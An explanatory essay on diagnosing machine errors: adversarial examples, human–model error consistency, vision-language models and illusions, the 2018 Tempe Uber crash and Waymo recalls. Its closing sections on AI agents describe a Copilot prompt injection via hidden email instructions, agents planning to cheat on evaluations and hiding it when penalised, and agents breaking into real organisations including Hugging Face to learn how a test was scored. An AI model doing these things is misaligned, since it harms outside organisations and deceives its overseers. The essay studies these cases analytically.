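If training gives a network's states their functions, Millikan and Neander would probably disagree about the altered dog as they do about the frog. Millikan would say the state means "cat" and is false, while Neander would say it means the pattern itself and is true. The experiment suggests that the network responded to something in the image, but it doesn't show that the network made no mistake.

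Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every adversarial example. In his reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that don't transfer to other networks, and found that a new network could not learn to classify well from them. With these pictures, the first network seems to respond to something that has no useful connection with cats. A person who sees only a dog and the answer "cat" can't tell this kind of failure from the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe. Telling them apart takes further experiments, such as showing the picture to other networks or training a new one on many pictures like it.

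Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might slightly strengthen the visible signs of the target class, and he found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It is unlikely to explain the result with the fixed swap, where the visible signs overwhelmingly favour the wrong answer. He also pointed out that the formal definition is too broad, because adding a useless fragile pattern to a useful robust one produces a sum that is both useful and fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that a network trained on alterations to such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

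*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. If this is the cause, a small change to a picture could activate the network's "cat" feature by interference, without adding anything associated with cats.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that many of the hidden patterns are useful for prediction. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he suggests that people may miss them because our eyes are not sharp enough, or because we can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. He argues that we need a theory of artefacts in deep learning, which would let us treat some of these patterns as artefacts and not as properties of the objects in the picture. Lens flare, for example, is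 an artefact that can leave bright discs in a photograph. A viewer can correctly use the discs to work out where the sun was, but misperceives the scene if they take them for flying saucers. If some of a classifier's patterns are like this, whether it makes an error depends on what it takes the pattern to be a sign of, and we can't learn that from its one-word answer.

### Do networks and people fail on the same pictures?

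Two classifiers can both be 80% accurate and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured whether two observers, human or machine, tend to fail on the same ones. They first calculated how often the observers would agree by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

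c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the observed share is c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. By chance they should both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so c_exp = 0.68. The score then depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

| Errors in common | Both right or both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
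| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

The correction for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on 90.5% of pictures even if their errors are unrelated.

In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Someone has to decide whether shape or texture determines the correct label. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S, which its developers modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50.

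Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably recognise objects in different ways. They were careful not to claim the converse, that observers who make the same errors must work the same way. κ does not depend on which wrong answers were given. If a person takes a cat for a dog and a network takes it for a lorry, that counts as agreement, although they misperceived the cat differently.

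### Newer models and the human ceiling

Later networks are closer to people on this measure, but the results are uneven. *LAION-C* (2025), which used heavily distorted pictures, found agreement between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people agreed with one another more than with almost any model, whatever the distortion.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports the highest recent κ scores. It tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people in an earlier experiment. The people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 models were more accurate. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Only four models reached it: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). With only 80 pictures, the differences between these four mean little. Newer models don't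 always score higher, since Claude Opus 4.7 (0.329) and Opus 4.8 (0.389) both scored below Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label on 77.5% of the silhouettes, but it gave the people's most common answer on 81.2%. Some of its answers were therefore errors when judged by the label but expected when judged by what people see. However, there is no single human pattern to match, since κ between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

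*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that error consistency with people must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if a model makes no errors and a person is right on 72% of pictures, they agree on 72% of them, exactly the share expected by chance, so κ is zero. A low κ is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate model sees differently from people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to rescale κ between its theoretical limits, which is meant to make it independent of accuracy.

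### Performance and competence

The ten people had seen each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, while the models had no such limit. Some of the people's errors may therefore reflect the short viewing time rather than how people recognise shapes. Cognitive scientists call this a difference between performance and competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system using it. For example, a person who knows how to spell "receive" may still mistype it.

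The psychologist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He asks when a difference between human and machine behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity, and when it reflects only a superficial failure. A classifier, for example, has to output one of its labels, so it can't indicate that a picture looks a bit like a cat but is really a dog. Buckner discusses an experiment that gave people a more similar task, choosing the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label well above chance. So people can sometimes see what the classifier was responding to, although they would answer differently if asked what was in the picture.

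The distinction can also excuse too much, since a defender can blame any failure on the test conditions. It is most convincing when a fairer test removes the failure. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls "anthropofabulation", of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do. The ten people did not name every silhouette correctly, so expecting a network to do so would hold it to a higher standard than they met.

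### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

The accurate answer to a question about a picture is usually also the answer people would give, but the two standards conflict for optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal to people. Researchers have used such pictures to test vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The models' training data presumably includes a lot of text about famous illusions, so they might give either answer without comparing the lines.

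Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested for this with pictures that only resemble illusions. One shows the Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths, and another replaces the duck-rabbit drawing with an ordinary duck. He scored answers by whether they were human-like because he thought there was no neutral standard of accuracy for answers about illusions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models of the eight he tested, treated most of these ordinary pictures as illusions. They did even worse when the question called the picture a visual illusion.

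Resemblance to a famous figure is only one possible cause of these errors. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) compared fake illusions with control pictures without the elements that produce an illusion. Those elements strongly influenced GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 made about as many mistakes without them. The paper suggests that models may tend to call two similar figures the same.

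Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They changed each figure by various amounts so that the correct answer was reversed, and made matching pictures without the misleading elements. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question, such as whether two lines were the same, and its opposite. The table shows the results for three of the models:

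| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original, misleading elements removed | Changed, misleading elements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 often missed the change in the plain pictures, but it nearly always missed it in the illusions. Sun and colleagues conclude that it was recalling the textbook answer. On size illusions, telling it to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on changed figures by 64 percentage points, which they take as a sign that it could see the difference. But its score on the originals fell by 84 points. A model that had merely switched from answering "same" to "different" would produce much the same result.

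### Looking longer and being longer

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which line *is* longer and which *looks* longer. He drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions. Some reversed the misleading elements, which should make the other line look longer, and others left them out.

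When asked about the physical fact, Sonnet with extended thinking gave the illusory answer in 0.6% of cases. When Watanabe told it that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer "even so", it gave the illusory answer in 87%. The words "even so" encourage a model to choose a side, so he also did a separate count of only the answers that chose one. Of these, 85% named the side that looks longer to people, whereas a preference for "top" or "left" alone would have given 50%. Haiku without extended thinking scored 55%, close to chance.

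This resembles a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal. But Watanabe acknowledges that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. For five illusions, including the Kanizsa triangle, models gave the illusory answer even to control pictures that should not produce the illusion. He also tested no human observers, relying instead on earlier research for what people see.

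Sonnet's good answers about physical lengths don't settle this either. In the illusions that compare two things, the two were always equal, which is also the textbook answer. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control pictures without the misleading elements, where Sonnet almost always detected them. So he did not test a real difference inside a famous figure, the case GPT-5 got wrong. Probing Sonnet's internal activity for line length might help by showing whether any part of it represents one of the equal lines as longer.

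### Four verdicts on the same answers

On the observer-relative view, Sonnet's answer that the top line looks longer is correct for a designer who wants to know how people will see a chart, but would be wrong for an engineer who wanted the actual lengths. GPT-5's answer that two lines of different lengths are the same would be wrong for both.

Dennett would look for the interpretation that best predicts the answers. A good candidate for GPT-5 is that it mistakes the changed figure for the famous one. That would be a perceptual error about which figure it is seeing, and only indirectly about length. A general habit of answering "same" predicts the answers less well, because GPT-5 was right about half of the changed pictures once the misleading elements were removed.

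On function-based theories, GPT-5 may have a state that training shaped to occur when the Müller-Lyer illusion is present, and that state would be false of the changed figure. Sonnet's answer is harder to judge because, if training rewarded it for describing pictures as people do, "the top line looks longer" may be what it should say, even if nothing in the model represents the line as longer.

On Bickhard's view, a model that only gives a one-word answer makes no error of its own, since it has no expectation that could fail. Giving a model the means to check its answer may not be enough. Sun and colleagues drew grids and alignment marks over some of their size illusions, which would help a person compare the figures, but 12 of the 15 models did worse on the marked versions.

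## Explaining the failures of robots, cars and AI agents

When a classifier gives a wrong answer in an experiment, researchers can change the picture and run the classifier again. After a crash or a break-in, investigators have to work out what to repair from whatever record remains. They may conclude that the machine misperceived its surroundings, that it was pursuing a goal nobody intended, or that people expected it to do something it was not built for. Someone standing next to a robot has to make the same judgement without a record.

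### Guessing what a robot has seen

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See*, tested how well people can tell what a robot has perceived. The 155 participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two baskets in front of it. In the videos, an experimenter puts a ball in the left basket, draws a curtain in front of the robot, and silently moves the ball to the right basket. Someone then asks the robot where the ball is, and it answers by pointing.

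An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms each participant looked at before either arm moved. Looking at the left arm suggests that the participant thinks the robot still believes the ball is on the left, while looking at the right arm suggests that the participant thinks the robot saw the ball move. Psychologists use the same kind of test to find out whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

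Thirty people watched each video, but most of them looked at neither arm in time. With an opaque blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 who did look chose the left arm, so most of them assumed that the robot couldn't see through it. With a transparent shower curtain, four of ten chose the left arm, about what guessing would produce. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that ten looks may have been too few to reveal a tendency.

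In a second experiment, the containers made distinctive noises that would have let a person behind the blackout curtain work out where the ball had gone. All eight looks were at the left arm. By the experiment's logic, this means viewers thought the robot had not heard the ball move, but Thellman and Ziemke conclude that viewers thought it had. Either the reported direction or the conclusion must be a mistake, so this result is weak evidence.

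They also tested whether people improve with practice. Viewers from the first experiment saw five trials in which the robot did not perceive as a person would. It either pointed to the right place despite the blackout curtain or pointed to the wrong place despite the transparent one. Correct predictions rose from 26% in the first trial to 64% in the second, and stayed between 69% and 75% in the remaining trials. In another experiment, the researchers told some viewers in advance what the robot could and couldn't perceive. These viewers were right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who were told nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. The information clearly helped only with the robot that could supposedly see through the blackout curtain.

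Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's perception by watching it, but viewers could also have done well just by expecting the correct arm to switch each time. The ball changed sides in the opposite direction on each trial, so the correct arm alternated. An unpredictable order would have ruled out this simpler explanation.

The Pepper in the videos also had no working vision, so the viewers who predicted its pointing correctly were not tracking anything it had seen. Dennett could still call "it can see through the curtain" a useful interpretation of the few movements they watched, although he would want it to predict much more than pointing. An internalist would say the viewers made good predictions from a false belief about the robot.

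### What the car in Tempe registered

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the Volvo with experimental driving software, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software is long out of date, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used its detailed log to reconstruct what the software had registered.

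The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things: a goal that is typical of that class, such as following the lane, and the object's earlier positions. But when it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The results were as follows:

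| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
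| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

Each time its classification changed, the software treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as something that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her earlier positions again, it combined them with the goal of following the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have given her no definite goal, because she wasn't near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

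The predicted paths are clearer errors than the labels. The label "bicycle" was partly right, since there was a bicycle in front of the car, but the prediction that it would travel along the left lane was false, because the pedestrian was walking across that lane. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the log shows what Turing called errors of conclusion, but no errors of functioning.

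By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed the bicycle in the car's path and registered that a collision was imminent. The software's label for the bicycle was still doubtful, but Uber's design of the emergency response mainly determined what happened next. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software waited one second before any emergency braking. It would then brake hard only if it could prevent the collision altogether without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds. With 0.2 seconds left, the software therefore sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

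### Behaviour, logs and aims

An onlooker would have seen only a car that didn't brake hard for a pedestrian. That fits a car that had not detected her, a car that expected her to stay out of its way, and a car that had detected the danger and was waiting. The log shows that the second description was true until shortly before the crash and the third was true after that. Other statements about the crash depend on more than the log:

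| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The car did not brake hard | Behaviour |
| The software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the left lane | The log |
| That prediction was false | The log and the woman's actual path |
| The one-second wait was not a malfunction | Uber's account of the design |
| The car should have braked sooner | What Uber and the public wanted from it |

The third statement needs an account of what the log entries mean. The words in the log came from Uber's engineers, so a defender of the observer-relative view could say the entries are about bicycles and lanes only for those engineers. But the software also used the entries. When it classified an object as a bicycle, that changed the path it predicted for the object, which affected how the software steered and braked. An internalist can say that the entry "left lane" stood for a place on the road because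 of its role in steering the car, whatever name the engineers gave the entry.

Bickhard would ask whether the software could have detected its own error. It predicted where the woman would go and then received new readings of her position, so in principle it could have found a mismatch. But whenever it reclassified her, it stopped using the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing.

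Even a detailed log leaves room for disagreement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, lists the first classification of the pedestrian as "vehicle" in its timeline but as "other" in its text. This is probably because the radar detected her first and classified her as a vehicle, while the lidar, a laser sensor, detected her 0.4 seconds later and classified her as "other".

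*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to sort the causes of a self-driving car's crash. In its invented example, debris on the camera makes the car misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds up, hits a bump it couldn't detect, and crashes into a wall. The paper distinguishes how the car represented the sign, what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), and what affected the outcome without affecting the representation (the bump). To sort a cause, we can ask what would change without it. The car would have read the sign correctly without the debris, but it would still have misread it without the bump.

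In Tempe, the rule that set aside earlier positions affected how the software interpreted what the woman was doing. The one-second wait affected only the response to her, as did the behaviour of the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the listener a picture that further observations don't contradict, even if nobody can show it is correct. That may be enough for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next, but not for an engineer when two explanations fit the evidence equally well and call for different repairs.

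The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator did not watch the road or the software, and that Uber had contributed by assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. It treated the software's inability to classify the woman or predict her path as a limitation whose risks Uber had failed to manage. The NTSB therefore put most of the blame on people who relied too heavily on an unfinished machine. This finding is compatible with the claim that the software misperceived her, because identifying the probable cause of a crash does not settle whether the machine's state was in error.

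### A car that stopped and asked

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a more recent case. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB published this preliminary account in March 2026, before determining a probable cause.

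The car's stop and its question are evidence that its software had detected something like a school bus but had not determined whether the signals were active. Why it drove on is less clear. The assistant's answer may have led the software to register the signals as inactive, in which case the error came from a person rather than a sensor. Or the software may have continued to register active signals but given the answer priority. The car would have driven on in either case, and the video evidence the NTSB cites can't show which happened. The assistant may also have misread the picture or misunderstood the question.

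Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, including one that followed the Waymo car. Their drivers may not have noticed the signals, or may have noticed them and been in a hurry. The same uncertainty therefore applies to the human drivers as to the Waymo car, though someone could ask the drivers whether they noticed the signals.

Waymo had already tried to correct a related fault. A month before the Austin incident, it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars had stopped for school buses but set off again too soon. All the affected cars had received new software by then. But a software update would not necessarily help when a person gives the car the wrong answer.

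Behaviour is sometimes more informative than it was in Austin. In another case in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Unlike the Tempe car's behaviour, the braking is some evidence that the car had detected the person it hit. It doesn't show whether the software had classified the student as a pedestrian.

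### Official reports that leave the cause open

Manufacturers' descriptions of defects often don't separate perception from priorities. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributed collisions with gates and chains to how the cars had detected the object or how they had responded to it.

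These descriptions may cover several incidents with different causes, so the "or" doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's engineers didn't know what caused each one. Although a regulator may care more about whether the cars now avoid gates, anyone who wants to know whether the same fault will cause trouble elsewhere needs to know which part of the software it was in. A car that fails to recognise chains may also miss other thin objects, whereas one that recognises chains but responds badly may have no trouble seeing them.

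NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Such a car may have perceived the flood correctly and responded wrongly, or it may have detected the water but underestimated its depth. To rule out the second explanation, an engineer would have to check what depth the software estimated, if it estimated one at all.

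Regulators have also begun to ask whether a car can detect that its own perception has become unreliable. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, concerns driving software that may not detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and may not alert the driver in time. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* reports that the investigation had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The ability to detect such a failure is close to Bickhard's idea of error that a system can detect for itself, though NHTSA's interest is practical, because a driver can take over only if the car warns them early enough.

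### Errors that an AI agent's behaviour reveals

An AI agent built on a language model can be wrong about its surroundings even though it has no lidar, for example by overlooking a file or mistaking a stranger's instruction for its user's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts methods from aviation and other fields where investigators look for a chain of causes. It sorts those causes into system factors (such as training data and the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as a web page with malicious text) and cognitive errors.

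It then divides cognitive errors by the function that failed, with the example of an assistant that is adding online payments to a website:

| Function | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Observation | It overlooks existing code and plans to write the same thing again |
| Understanding | It doesn't realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly |
| Decision-making | It builds its own form for card details instead of using a safer ready-made one |
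| Action | It leaves out the code that handles errors |

The paper defines all of these as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour and does not assume that the four functions match separate steps inside the agent. This lets an investigator record that something went wrong without first deciding whether the agent has beliefs.

An agent's behaviour shows that there was an error, but identifying which function failed often requires other evidence. For example, if the assistant writes code that already exists, it may have overlooked the existing code, which would be a failure of observation, or it may have found the code and decided that a new version would be better. The finished program could be identical in both cases. The paper treats its categories as sources of hypotheses and recommends that developers keep records of what an agent received, what it wrote while reasoning, and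 what it did.

The paper's main case study is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish these instructions from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and obeyed them anyway. Only the first would be a mistake about where the instructions came from. The paper leaves both possibilities open and says that investigating further would require Copilot's activity logs, its written reasoning and the documentation of its defences.

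### Can an agent's written reasoning be trusted?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes "this server is part of the test" and then attacks the server, the sentence is weaker evidence of why it acted than "bicycle" was in the Uber car's record. The car's software used its classification to calculate a path, and the engineers could trace how. A language model's sentence becomes part of the text that the model works from, so it can influence what the model does next. But the sentence may not give the real reason for the action, because other influences can affect the action without appearing in the text.

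In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions. They gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Someone who read only those arguments would have been wrong about why the models chose (A).

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which an agent's written reasoning showed its plan to cheat in an evaluation. The researchers also found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. How much an investigator can learn from written reasoning therefore depends partly on whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote.

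Training probably makes some of an agent's statements more informative than others. An agent penalised in training for admitting to cheating has little reason to write "I will cheat", so the sentence is fairly strong evidence of intent if it appears. "I thought this was only a test" is weaker evidence, because training that rewarded innocent explanations could produce it whether or not the agent believed it was in a test. An experimenter can check whether the sentence affected the agent's behaviour by correcting it and running the agent again from the same point. If the agent stops once the text says the server belongs to a real company, the original sentence probably did affect its behaviour. This method resembles editing a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, except that anyone can read the words being edited.

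### Two disclosures from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests of the models' computer-security skills, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Since the tests were misconfigured, at least part of the cause was how people had set them up, but we can't tell from this what the models took those systems to be.

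The model may have mistaken a real organisation for a practice target, much as someone might fire a real gun believing it was a stage prop. Or it may have recognised that the organisation was real and carried on, in which case it made no such mistake about its surroundings. The break-in alone is equally good evidence for both explanations. Logs could show what information the model had received about its targets, and its written reasoning might show how it interpreted that information, subject to the doubts above.

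The other disclosure concerns a goal. Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

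The attack alone is consistent with either aim, so METR's conclusion needs other evidence. Messages between agents can be better evidence than an agent's private reasoning in one respect, because if other agents act on a message and succeed, it was probably accurate about whatever they relied on. But an accurate message about a plan can still leave out why its author wants the plan to work.

METR was therefore right to write "seemed", and its conclusion does not identify a final goal. An agent might want to understand the scoring because it wants a high score, because it wants to complete the task as the scorer defined it, or because training had rewarded it for investigating how tests work. We also cannot infer from this aim whether the agents believed Hugging Face's systems were within the limits of the exercise, since an agent can have an unwanted goal and also misunderstand its situation.

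### What to repair

Choosing between these explanations matters most when someone has to decide what to change. If a machine misperceived something, it needs better sensing, better use of what it senses, or clearer information about its situation. If it had a different goal, it needs different training or priorities. If people expected the wrong thing, they need a better description of the machine or a safer way of working with it.

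| Diagnosis | Possible repair | Evidence against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| It misperceived | Keep a pedestrian's earlier positions; label real systems clearly in a test | It does the same thing when it has registered the facts correctly |
| It had another goal | Change what training rewards, or what a car gives priority to | It behaves as intended as soon as it registers the facts correctly |
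| We expected wrongly | Tell operators what the machine cannot do, and supervise them | It does something its accurate description rules out |

The wrong repair can make an agent's behaviour worse. Clearer labels will not stop an agent that recognises a real organisation and attacks it anyway, and might help it choose its targets. If the only fault was a badly labelled test, retraining the agent to be more cautious may make it refuse legitimate work.

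After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed several things at once. It repaired the software's perception by making it keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. It changed how the car responded by removing the one-second wait and allowing hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and monitored the operators' attention while they drove.

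Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its new software. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started to brake more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Uber's own simulation. The software also included other changes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions. Making several changes at once is sensible when lives are at stake, but it makes it harder to learn which explanation was right.

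Some repairs work whichever explanation is right. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A separate braking system like this can help whether Uber's software had misclassified the woman or was merely waiting. Similarly, a filter that removes hidden instructions from emails protects an assistant whether it would have mistaken them for its user's or knowingly obeyed them.

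Better descriptions may be the least reliable fix. In Thellman and Ziemke's experiments, telling people what a robot could perceive had no clear overall effect on their predictions. The operator in Tempe was supposed to watch for failures in software that everyone involved knew was unfinished, yet she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone.
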